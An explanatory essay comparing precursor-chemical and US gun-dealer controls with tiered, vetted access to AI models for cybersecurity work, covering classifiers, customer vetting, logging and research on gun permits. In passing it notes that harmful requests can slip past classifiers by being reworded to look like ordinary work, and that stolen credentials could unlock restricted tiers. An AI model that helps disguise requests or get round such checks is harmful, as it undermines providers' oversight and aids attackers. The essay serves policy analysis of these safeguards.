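# What precursor-chemical and gun-dealer controls teach about tiered access to capable AI models

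## Precursor chemicals, licensed gun dealers and restricted AI models

Under tiered access, a company offers the public an AI model with safeguards that block certain requests, and offers vetted customers a version with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described OpenAI as already doing this in computer security, and Anthropic, a rival US company, as preparing a formal programme. Other trades have worked in a similar way for decades. Firms that sell certain chemicals must identify their buyers, keep records and report unusual orders, because the same chemicals are used to make illegal drugs and homemade bombs. A US gun dealer needs a federal licence and must check buyers before handing over a gun.

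Controls on precursor chemicals and gun dealers are old enough that researchers have measured some of their effects, including some that nobody wanted. Most of the AI programmes are too new for that. The research on the older controls could serve as a guide if the three trades are really alike, which is easiest to judge by following one product through each.

### A packet of cold tablets

A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that is also used to make an illegal drug or a homemade explosive. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is the decongestant in many cold and sinus tablets, but it is also an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine. A precursor on a legal list is called a scheduled chemical, and anyone who sells it takes on duties such as registration, record keeping and reporting.

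Bulk production of pseudoephedrine takes capital and exacting technique, and Franco (2007) wrote in *Methamphetamine*, a background paper for the US Congress, that only a handful of companies worldwide did it. India is a major exporter, and the United States plans to import more than any other country, according to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors how governments apply the UN drug treaties. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government can notify the importing government through the board's online system, and the importing government can object. Kenya objected to a shipment of 500 kilograms from India in May 2024 because the Kenyan importer had no permit. In the year to November 2024, governments sent 5,506 of these notices for pseudoephedrine and the closely related ephedrine, covering almost 1,700 tons of pseudoephedrine alone. UN News (2026) reported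 over 34,000 planned shipments of all internationally scheduled precursors in 2025.

In the United States, the importer, the manufacturer that makes the tablets and the distributor that carries them to shops must all register every year with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) sets the national ceiling for 2026 at 186,617,466 grams of pseudoephedrine for sale, or about 187 metric tons. The distributor may supply only shops that have certified to DEA that they trained their staff and understand the rules.

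The last step, the retail sale, is the one most people know. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), require the pharmacy to store pseudoephedrine tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer must show photo identification and sign a logbook, and can buy no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day. The sale of a single package containing 60 milligrams or less needs no logbook entry.

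Several layers of law govern this chain. At the international level, Article 12 of the 1988 UN drug convention, published by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC, 1988), obliges governments to monitor trade in scheduled chemicals between countries. Manufacturers, traders and retailers must report suspicious orders to the authorities, meaning orders whose size, frequency or pattern is unusual for a lawful buyer. The article also provides for the advance notices between governments. It exempts finished medicines, so it covers a chemical shipped as bulk powder but not the same chemical in packaged tablets. INCB has long encouraged governments to control both in the same way, but each government decides in its national law whether to do so.

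The United States had the same gap at first. Its Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 required firms to keep records and file reports on certain transactions in 20 chemicals, and on sales of machines for making tablets and capsules. Franco notes that the Act did not cover ordinary over-the-counter tablets. Congress added those in stages during the 1990s. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then introduced the identity check, the logbook and the 3.6-gram limit for retail sales, along with the production and import quotas. By the time of DEA's *Chemical Handler's Manual* (2022), the list had grown from 20 chemicals to 47.

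In the European Union, Regulation 273/2004 governs internal trade in drug precursors. It requires firms that handle the most sensitive chemicals to hold a licence, obtain a written statement of use from their customers, and report suspicious orders. Regulation 111/2005 governs trade across the EU's outer border and adds export and import permits. The European Commission has proposed replacing both with a single regulation, according to a World Trade Organization notice (WTO, 2026).

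The EU has a dedicated law on explosives precursors, Regulation 2019/1148. These chemicals are easy to obtain, and terrorists used them in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists two aims for the regulation: to limit what the general public can obtain, and to make firms along the whole supply chain report suspicious transactions. Countries have some choice in how they limit public access. Of the 28 the Commission lists (the EU members and Norway), 17 have an outright ban for the general public and eight have some kind of licensing scheme. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain name a national law without giving its type.

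### A handgun

A licensed manufacturer puts a serial number on the frame of each new handgun. The gun usually goes through a wholesaler before it reaches a dealer, and both also need federal licences. At the shop, the buyer shows identification and fills in a federal form with questions about criminal record and other grounds for refusal. The dealer then submits the buyer's details to the FBI's national background-check system and gets back an instruction to proceed, refuse or wait.

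Two main statutes govern gun dealers. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires them to hold a licence and record their sales, and forbids them to supply certain groups of people, including anyone with a felony conviction. The Brady Act of 1993 added the background check. Before then, a dealer in a state with no check of its own mostly had to rely on buyers' signed statements that they were eligible.

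These duties fall on businesses. Federal law does not require a private owner who occasionally sells a gun to get a licence or run a background check, although some states require a check. Controls on handguns are therefore tight from the factory to the first retail buyer and much looser after that.

### A request to an AI model

In the AI case, the seller is a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. The model is hosted, which means it stays on the provider's computers and the customer never takes possession of it. The customer sends a request, such as a question or a file of code with an instruction, and the model returns an answer.

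To open an account, the customer accepts the provider's usage policy, which typically prohibits using the model to break into other people's computers or build weapons. After that, an automatic filter called a classifier judges whether a request or an answer falls in a blocked category. If it does, the provider can refuse the request or hand it to a less capable model.

Anthropic chose the second course for Claude Fable 5, which it announced for general release in June 2026. The model's safeguards redirect some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate security work might also be redirected. Customers who pass Anthropic's vetting may get a version that redirects fewer requests.

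A usage policy has a quite different legal basis from the controls on the tablets and the handgun. It is a private contract that the provider writes, can rewrite, and enforces mainly by suspending accounts. A pharmacy that skips the logbook breaks federal law, while a customer who breaches a usage policy risks losing the service, unless the conduct is also a crime. However, the customer of a hosted model must send every new request to the provider, whereas a pharmacist cannot see what happens to the tablets after the sale.

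### The same item in honest and dishonest hands

Most buyers in all three trades are honest. The US ceiling for pseudoephedrine in 2026 equals about 52 million purchases at the full daily limit, though some of that amount is for export and reserve stocks. Worldwide, INCB counted a little over 15 tons of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine seized in 2023, which is under one percent of the roughly 1,800 tons in the following year's export notices. The comparison is loose because seizures include only what police and customs found, and only 115 governments had sent in their 2023 figures by the board's cut-off date. The true illegal share is surely higher, but it would have to be many times higher before the typical buyer was no longer someone with a cold. Comparable figures for guns and AI requests are harder to find, but nobody seriously argues that most customers of gun shops or AI companies are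 criminals.

A seller cannot learn a buyer's purpose by inspecting the product. Pseudoephedrine is the same substance whether it goes to an illegal laboratory or a bathroom cabinet, and a pistol is the same whether someone buys it for home defence or for a robbery.

With AI, the point is easiest to see in computer security. Suppose a customer uploads the code of a server program and asks the model to find a flaw that would let an outsider log in without a password, and to prove the flaw is real. A hospital's security engineer has good reason to ask for this, because she needs to know what to repair and her managers will want proof before they agree to take the server offline. An extortionist who plans to lock up the hospital's files would send the same request with the same code, and the most useful answer would be the same for both.

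A classifier that reads only this request cannot tell the two users apart. Letting both requests through helps the extortionist, while blocking both may leave the hospital's flaw open. Penn's remark about legitimate work getting routed away describes the second outcome. Earlier messages in the conversation, the account's history or the name of the employer behind the account might help. But the last two are facts about the customer, and so is most of what the earlier messages would reveal.

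Customer screening means checking a buyer's identity, eligibility and stated purpose before supplying them. (Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC.) Sellers in all three trades screen customers, but they emphasize different checks. The pharmacist checks identity and counts grams, and does not have to judge why the buyer wants the tablets. The gun dealer relies heavily on eligibility, which mostly depends on the buyer's past. An AI provider that vets a security firm has to consider purpose, because the firm's request may be indistinguishable from an attacker's.

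Instead of screening buyers, a country can ban an explosives precursor for the general public. Shopkeepers then don't have to judge individual customers, but any honest private users lose access. A ban is tolerable when households can manage without the chemical, but much harder to justify for a common cold remedy or for the software tools that defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

Where sellers do screen, controls can still fail in two ways. One is diversion, the movement of a controlled good out of the lawful channel to an unauthorised user. In a recent case, France gave notice through the official system of an export to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. INCB flagged the shipment as suspicious and, after meeting with all the countries concerned, came to believe that it had been diverted inside the European Union.

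Displacement occurs when users or makers switch to another source or a substitute after one source is restricted. It can happen even when every regulated seller complies perfectly. According to the DEA, US firms shipped fewer chemicals to cocaine-manufacturing countries after the 1988 Act, and suppliers elsewhere took over the business. Better record keeping by American companies could not have prevented this. The US government responded by campaigning for other governments to adopt chemical controls, centered on the 1988 UN convention.

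## What is controlled and how it is sorted into tiers

A drum of solvent, a pistol and an account with an AI provider differ in five ways that affect what a seller can do to control them.

| Property | Precursor chemical | Gun | Access to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the units? | Yes, by weight or volume | Yes, one by one, by serial number | Requests and accounts, yes; the help a customer gets from them, no |
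| Can the seller take it back after the sale? | No | No | Future access, yes; answers already given, no |
| Does the seller see the use? | No | No | Sees requests and answers, but not what the customer does with them |
| How many makers are there? | A handful for bulk pseudoephedrine, many for common solvents | Thousands of licensed manufacturers in the United States alone | A few companies for the most capable models |
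| How general are the uses? | Often several industries | Narrow | Almost any work with text or code |

Quotas like the US ceiling on pseudoephedrine depend on counting. An AI provider can count a customer's requests exactly, but it learns very little from the total, because ten thousand requests may be routine and a single one may be part of an attack on a hospital. The closest thing to a quota in the AI programmes is a cap on users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's rules for vetted security customers, allows an organisation up to 75 approved users in one tier and 25 in another.

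Access is easier to control for now because few developers make models this capable. Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other developers would have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If those models were open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware could run them without going through a provider.

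Hosted access has two advantages over chemicals and guns. The provider can revoke a customer's access, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A government can also suspend access to a whole model, which it could not do with pistols already in people's homes. Anthropic announced that the US government issued an export-control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5.

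Providers normally keep a log as well, though not always. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse, except organisations that already hold an exemption. Approval for OpenAI's programme does not include zero data retention, in which the provider stores no requests or answers; OpenAI treats that separately.

A model's generality makes it hard to control. Drug precursors go into perfumes, batteries, fertiliser and plastics, and lawful users in the EU use more than 10.6 million tonnes of them a year, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). A supplier could still list the main uses of any one chemical, but nobody could do this for a model that audits code for one customer and teaches algebra to the next. Restricting the whole model would cut off the algebra student too, so providers restrict kinds of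 request instead.

A provider also can't take back an answer once the customer has it. The customer can copy it any number of times and keep it even after losing the account. A drug maker, by contrast, uses up a kilogram of precursor and has to buy more, so suppliers and police can notice a pattern in the purchases. The provider's best chance to prevent misuse is therefore before it sends the answer.

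### Chemicals: names, weights and concentrations

US law puts drug precursors on two lists. List I covers the chemicals most important to making an illegal drug, and a firm needs a DEA registration to distribute, import or export them. List II covers supporting chemicals, such as solvents, that have very large legal markets. A firm can sell those without registering, but it must keep records once its sales to a customer pass a threshold. For toluene, a solvent in paint thinner, the threshold for domestic sales is 50 gallons in a calendar month. Some List I chemicals have no threshold, so the duties apply to any amount.

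The EU's current system has more tiers, as described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Category 1 contains the chemicals that form the core of a drug's molecule, without which nobody can make the drug. Category 2 contains less sensitive chemicals, which the rules for internal trade split into two groups by risk of diversion. Category 3 contains bulk chemicals that are important for making drugs but have widespread lawful uses. Category 4 applies only to trade across the EU's outer border and covers medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. About 4,000 businesses held a licence or registration in 2023, not counting the many sellers of bulk chemicals and medicines who need neither.

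Both systems weigh how much illicit drug makers need a chemical against how many people buy it for legal uses. They regulate bulk solvents lightly, even though drug makers use a great deal of them, because strict rules would fall mostly on paint shops and factories.

The EU's explosives regulation restricts some household chemicals by concentration, because a list of names alone would not separate dilute products from much more dangerous concentrated ones. Shops may sell hydrogen peroxide to anyone at up to 12 percent by weight, so hair bleach and disinfectant stay available. A member state may license private individuals to buy it at up to 35 percent, and only businesses and professional users can have it above that. The regulation sets no limit on private purchases of a second group of chemicals, but sellers must report suspicious transactions.

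### Guns: ordinary and specially registered firearms

The United States sorts guns into an ordinary tier and a stricter one. Common rifles, shotguns and handguns fall under the 1968 Act. The National Firearms Act of 1934 adds duties for machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and destructive devices such as grenades. The government keeps a registry of these items. A private buyer must submit fingerprints and a photograph, then wait for the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to approve the transfer. Congress cut the $200 transfer tax to zero from January 2026, except for machine guns and destructive devices. A 1986 law froze the civilian stock of machine guns, so a private buyer can acquire only one from before the freeze.

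An inspector can settle most of these questions by measuring, since a rifle is ordinary only if its barrel is at least 16 inches long. Products that fall just outside a definition are harder to classify. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. ATF classed bump stocks as machine guns in 2018, after a gunman used them in a mass shooting in Las Vegas. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The statute defines a machine gun as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", and the majority held that a rifle with a bump stock does not. Because Congress had defined machine guns by their mechanism, the law did not cover a device that achieved much the same result in another way.

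### Project Glasswing and the Fable–Mythos split

In April 2026 Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to roughly 50 invited organisations under the name Project Glasswing. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

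Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners mainly because of the damage that an attack on them would do, though they also had to meet security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A chemical licence, by contrast, depends on how safely the applicant can handle the product.

An invitation list can't grow very large, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. It also wrote on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of a model with these abilities.

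Anthropic responded later that month by broadly blocking dual-use cyber work, meaning tasks that help attackers and defenders alike. Fable 5 made the Mythos model widely available with those blocks in place, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Drug companies have tried something similar with tablets that make pseudoephedrine hard to extract, but they have to settle the design before the tablets leave the factory, whereas Anthropic can loosen or tighten Fable's safeguards while people are using it.

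### The Anthropic and OpenAI tiers

Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program originally offered vetted customers a single level of reduced safeguards. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would replace that level with three. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Daybreak Trusted Access, with two tiers above its standard service. The table shows both schemes as they stood at the start of December 2026. In the table, an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in, penetration testing is a simulated attack that the system's owner has authorised, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

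| Tier | What it permits | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general access | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application needed | None |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing offensive tools and exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
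| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques | Organisations only | 25 |
| OpenAI, Standard | Planning for threats, secure code review and patching, general defensive work | No application needed | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work | Individuals aged 18 or over, businesses, governments | None stated |
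| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled research into vulnerabilities | Organisations only, apart from a few existing exceptions | None stated |

Both companies draw their main line between defending systems and attacking them with permission, and both limit individual applicants to the defensive side. A freelance researcher who makes a living from offensive testing can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue but can reach the higher tiers only through an organisation. Anthropic's Specialized Access is narrower still, reserved for teams whose work requires high-risk offensive tests on systems like power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify the operator, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

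Anthropic includes the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier, and the tier determines which safeguards apply. At OpenAI, a tier's effect also depends on the model. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, because fewer refusals on that model require Red access. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

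A malware analyst with Blue approval can therefore have the same request allowed on an older model and blocked on a newer one. OpenAI presumably reasons that a stronger model gives an attacker more help with the same task, much as more concentrated peroxide is more useful to a bomb maker. But the EU's concentration limits stay fixed, while the most capable model changes every few months. If OpenAI kept to this pattern, Blue customers would always be some way behind the best model unless OpenAI regularly moved models down.

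Approval also permits less than a tier's name suggests. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an approved customer switches them on, and it forbids customers to extend Daybreak to their own clients. Anthropic lets approved firms apply separately to serve clients, provided the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which disable a system by overloading it.

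### Designer precursors

When a law lists chemicals individually, traffickers' chemists can slightly alter a scheduled chemical to make one the law does not name. These new substances are called designer precursors, and they have no known ordinary use. Bąkowski (2026) observed in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the EU's system of listing substances individually had run into difficulty as drug markets changed.

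The international list had 51 chemicals in December 2024, including 28 that governments had added since 2014. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) marks 22 of those 28 as designer precursors. Most of the recent additions are therefore relatives of chemicals that were already controlled.

Adding chemicals to the list is slow. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on 19 March 2024 to add 16 of these precursors, and the decision took effect on 3 December, more than eight months later. Traffickers also use many substances that are not on the list. INCB counted 147 distinct substances in the incidents that governments shared through its online system in the year to November 2024, and only 18 were under international control. Some of the other 129 will be ordinary industrial chemicals that drug makers also use, so the figure overstates the use of designer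 precursors, but it suggests how little a list of names covers.

One response is a much longer list. Experts for the European Commission's impact assessment tested three ways of covering about 100 possible designer precursors of amphetamine-type drugs: naming each one, describing families of related chemicals, and writing a general chemical formula. Names are the easiest for honest firms to check. The Commission estimated that a company needs one or two hours to check its products against a new substance using the standard registry number, and seven to 12 hours using another method of identification. About 1,200 companies would have to do this, so each added substance could take the industry from 1,200 to 14,400 hours.

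Scheduling chemicals by family means that a chemist has to alter a molecule more to get outside the law. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have all adopted some version of it, according to the European Commission. The UN's 2024 additions were a cautious step in the same direction. INCB proposed the 16 substances as two series attached to their parent chemicals, but each is still listed by name. INCB also circulates a surveillance list with broader definitions that cover common derivatives, but governments and firms follow it voluntarily. The drawback of a broad family is that it may include a useful chemical, which then needs an exemption.

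The EU proposal of December 2025 would classify chemicals both by family and by whether they have lawful uses. It would replace the present four categories with three. One would require a licence for chemicals with significant lawful uses and the highest risk of diversion, and another would require a simpler registration for external trade in bulk chemicals. The new Category 3 would ban making, trading or possessing designer precursors, with some exceptions. Researchers could use small quantities after notifying the authorities, and anyone who needed more, or had another lawful purpose, would need a licence. The UK Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026) notes that the Commission could control whole chemical families in this way and exempt particular members with lawful uses.

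This test suits designer precursors very well, because banning a substance that nobody buys lawfully hardly affects honest users. New relatives of a banned substance would not become illegal automatically, since the Commission would still have to add each substance or family to the list. It could do so through an urgent procedure, and customs officers would have wider powers to detain unlisted chemicals in the meantime. The experts behind the impact assessment expected designer precursors to remain "a moving target".

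How much the change would reduce supply is uncertain. In its draft assessment, the Commission estimated that the availability of precursors to drug makers would fall by 60 percent. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for a detailed explanation of that figure, and the Commission responded by presenting the estimate's limitations more prominently.

Two committees of the European Parliament backed the draft rules in early November 2026 by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They also proposed letting individual countries temporarily restrict a dangerous new substance while the Commission takes up to three months to decide whether the whole EU should act. Most of the regulation would apply only three years after it enters into force, so even if it is adopted in early 2027, the ban would not begin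 until 2030.

### Does sorting by activity avoid the problem?

Anthropic and OpenAI define their tiers by activity. Exploit development belongs in Red Team Access whatever software it concerns, so a new way of breaking into a server would fall there as soon as someone invented it. In that sense the AI tiers are broader than any chemical family, and an attacker cannot evade them by choosing a technique missing from a list.

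The classifier still has to identify which requests are exploit development. This is harder than identifying a powder in a laboratory, because the activities on either side of a tier boundary can be nearly the same. Anthropic allows customers with Defense Access to validate vulnerabilities, which means checking that a suspected flaw is real. The most convincing proof is code that uses the flaw to break in, but that code is already a simple exploit. A request from the hospital engineer who needs proof for her managers could therefore fall on either side of the boundary.

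The companies acknowledge some of the resulting errors. Anthropic tells approved customers to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows, and OpenAI warns that some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. Neither company's programme rules include an error rate or an estimate of how often harmful requests get through under a harmless description. Such requests are the nearest AI equivalent of designer precursors. They are harder to measure than mistaken blocks because a request that fools the classifier looks like ordinary work in the log.

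So activity tiers mostly move the problem into the classifier. One advantage is that a provider can update a classifier without waiting eight months for a UN decision to take effect. Another is that it can see failed attempts in its logs, whereas drug regulators often learn about a new precursor only when police seize some. But rewording a request is far easier than producing a new precursor, which takes a chemist and a factory.

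Anthropic's list of activities that it prohibits in every tier resembles the EU's Category 3. Both work best when no honest customer needs what is banned, as with help with extortion. Denial-of-service attacks are less clear-cut, since some security firms run them with the owner's permission to test whether a system can withstand them. The EU proposal has a procedure for the rare lawful user of a banned chemical, but Anthropic mentions no such procedure for these firms in its rules.

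Providers can also rely less on the classifier by limiting what the system returns. Claude Security, which Anthropic connected to Mythos 5 in August 2026, scans a customer's own code and returns a description of each flaw with a suggested repair. The customer cannot ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic judged the risk to be much lower when people receive only a specific output. That seems right for repairs, but a precise description of an unrepaired flaw is also useful to an attacker. EU precursor law makes a similar distinction by exempting certain mixtures that contain a scheduled chemical.

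Researchers had proposed several of these ideas before the companies adopted them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers should let people use powerful models through a controlled interface instead of giving out copies, so that developers could keep limiting what people did with them. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to computer security and described three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. It recommended choosing among them by the risk of the capability, and giving defenders priority even under the strictest approach. Project Glasswing fits denial by default with an exception for important defenders, while Defense Access is closer to managed access.

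*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that the provider verify a user's credentials, such as membership of a research institution, while a classifier assigns each answer to a subject category, such as advanced virology. The user sees the answer only if the credentials match the category. The classifier then has to recognise a subject rather than guess a motive, which is a much more realistic task. Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model, because a weaker outside filter may fail to interpret a stronger model's output. The scheme is conceptual and has not been tried on real customers. It also depends heavily on the credentials, since an impostor who obtained them would have access to everything in the category.

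## Checking who the buyer is and what the purchase is for

Screening can involve three questions: who the buyer is, whether they are eligible, and whether their purpose is lawful. A seller may be able to answer one of these well but not another. The hospital's security engineer can prove her identity with a passport, and her job and professional certificate suggest that she is eligible for access to attack tools. But none of this shows that the server she wants to test belongs to the hospital.

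### What each check establishes

Photo identification and a logbook establish who bought a packet of cold tablets. A shop can also use them for a narrow eligibility check, whether the buyer has reached the daily limit, but its own log can't show what the same person bought at other shops. Many US states have therefore linked pharmacies' logs electronically.

A gun dealer's background check mainly tests whether the buyer is eligible, and the buyer doesn't have to say why they want the gun. Federal law generally lets the dealer complete the sale if the FBI hasn't decided within three business days, so incomplete records tend to favour the buyer. Buyers under 21 can face a longer wait.

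Some states also require a permit to purchase. The buyer applies to a state or local law enforcement agency, often submitting fingerprints, and some states also require safety training or a test, according to County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*. This is still an eligibility check, but a public agency does it before the buyer goes to the shop. The sale can't go ahead without the permit, however long the agency takes.

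Under the EU's explosives regulation, authorities that license private buyers must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical and has a legitimate use for it, as the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains. They must also consider whether a weaker concentration or another substance would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. Someone who wants peroxide stronger than the 12 percent solution that shops sell freely may have to explain why 12 percent isn't enough.

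When the buyer is a business, the seller does the checking. The seller asks for proof of identity from the company's representative, the company's trade and registration number, and the intended use. It then has to judge whether that use fits the trade. A bookshop ordering a restricted chemical, for example, would have to explain why it needs it. A seller who has checked a customer within the past year can skip the questions unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

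### What AI applicants have to show

An individual who applies for Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three vetted tiers, needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. Every applicant describes their security work.

Anthropic also asks organisations to state formally that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, these are a second proof of identity at login and the replacement of API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. The rules tighten on 15 December 2026. These controls protect an approved account from thieves, much as the locked cabinet protects the tablets in a pharmacy, but they reveal little about the customer's own intentions.

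Red Team Access requires more evidence. An organisation must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. An established testing firm can then qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

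A certificate in offensive security helps in vetting an applicant because it is hard to fake and ties them to a professional record they could lose. The skill it certifies is not reassuring in itself, since skill makes an attacker more dangerous.

Anthropic comes closest to checking purpose with in-house and government red teams, which must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems authorises each test in advance. Whether a security test is lawful depends largely on the owner's permission, which is documented. A pharmacist or gun dealer has no similar document to ask for. However, Anthropic asks applicants only for a general confirmation about their team's tests, which is a much weaker check than seeing the permission for each one.

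Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. EU authorities similarly consider whether a weaker chemical would be enough. OpenAI asks for additional identification and a professional use case in *Request Daybreak Access*, and says that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

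| Check | Identity | Eligibility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pseudoephedrine sale | Photo identification, logbook | Whether the buyer is within the limit | Not checked |
| US gun background check | Photo identification, federal form | Criminal and other disqualifying records | Not checked |
| Permit to purchase a gun | Application to police, often fingerprints | Background check, sometimes training | Not usually the main test |
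| EU explosives licence, private buyer | Application to the national authority | Criminal record | Need, legitimate use, weaker alternatives |
| EU explosives sale, business buyer | Representative's identity, company number | Trade or profession | Whether the stated use fits the trade |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Identity document and possibly a selfie; business registration for organisations | Security controls for organisations | Description of the work |
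| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Business registration, applicant's identity | Accreditation, certificates or past work; stricter security controls | Description of the work; for some applicants, confirmation that each test is authorised |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Business registration, applicant's identity | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | What the lower tier prevents the team from doing |

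Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Two days is enough to compare a passport with a selfie and look up a company, but it leaves little time to investigate what an applicant intends to do.

### Asking customers to state their purpose

The European Commission's draft EU law, *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025), would no longer require firms to obtain written declarations of use from customers. The Commission says the declarations create administrative work "without clear benefits" for identifying suspicious transactions. It gives no figures for how many traffickers the declarations caught, but its reasoning is plausible, since a trafficker can falsely declare a lawful use.

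Under the proposal, sellers of the highest-risk chemicals with lawful uses would still have to verify that customers hold a licence. National authorities would examine a company's intentions once, before granting the licence, and sellers could then check the licence electronically. In effect, sellers would no longer have to ask about purpose at every sale.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that paper declarations cost 3,460 firms €22.5 million a year. A small or medium-sized firm spends 3.6 hours on each declaration and completes 38 a year. A digital check would take roughly 2.3 hours, and the Commission expects the whole change to save €17.6 million a year. But that figure also assumes that only 1,201 firms would still have to check their customers. If all 3,460 had to use the digital system, the same method gives a saving of about €8.4 million, so more than half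 of the expected saving depends on excusing firms from the check.

It is probably still useful for AI providers to ask applicants to describe their work, because they can compare the description with what the customer does next. A chemical supplier rarely sees inside the customer's factory, but if an account approved for malware analysis spends a week probing the servers of unrelated companies, the AI provider has the requests in its logs. A customer can still easily write a false description, but must then act consistently with it or rely on the provider not checking the logs.

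### Permits and background checks for guns

If stricter screening works better, we should see some sign of it in states that required a permit to buy a handgun. Connecticut introduced such a law in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007. These changes are unusually useful to researchers because they went in opposite directions.

Rudolph, Stuart, Vernick and Webster (2015) estimated what would have happened in Connecticut without the law by using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that had closely tracked Connecticut's homicide rate before the law. They estimated that firearm homicides were 40 percent lower over the first ten years than they would have been without it. They found no reduction in homicides committed without guns, as one would expect if the law worked by keeping guns from dangerous people.

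In Missouri, Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) estimated that firearm homicides rose by about a quarter after the repeal, again with no matching change in other homicides. McCourt and colleagues (2020) followed both states through 2017 and estimated a 28 percent reduction in firearm homicides in Connecticut and a 47 percent increase in Missouri. They found no comparable benefit in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit.

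California provides another test of background checks without a permit. In 1991 it extended checks to almost all private sales and barred people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours from having guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019), also using a synthetic control, found no net change in firearm homicides over the following ten years. Firearm suicides fell, but other suicides fell by a similar amount.

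These results make permits look much better than background checks at the point of sale, but there are good reasons for caution. The early Connecticut estimate compared the state mostly with Rhode Island, where a few dozen murders a year can change the rate a lot. Connecticut's law also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21 and required safety training. Missouri expanded its self-defence law in the same year it repealed its permit requirement. Private sellers in California may have ignored the law, in which case the weak result there is little evidence of what the checks do when people carry them out.

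It is also hard to separate the effect of one gun law from another, because states tend to have several in force together. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* notes that models designed to deal with this can lose the statistical power to detect an effect. So few states have adopted or repealed permit requirements that no method can estimate their effect very well.

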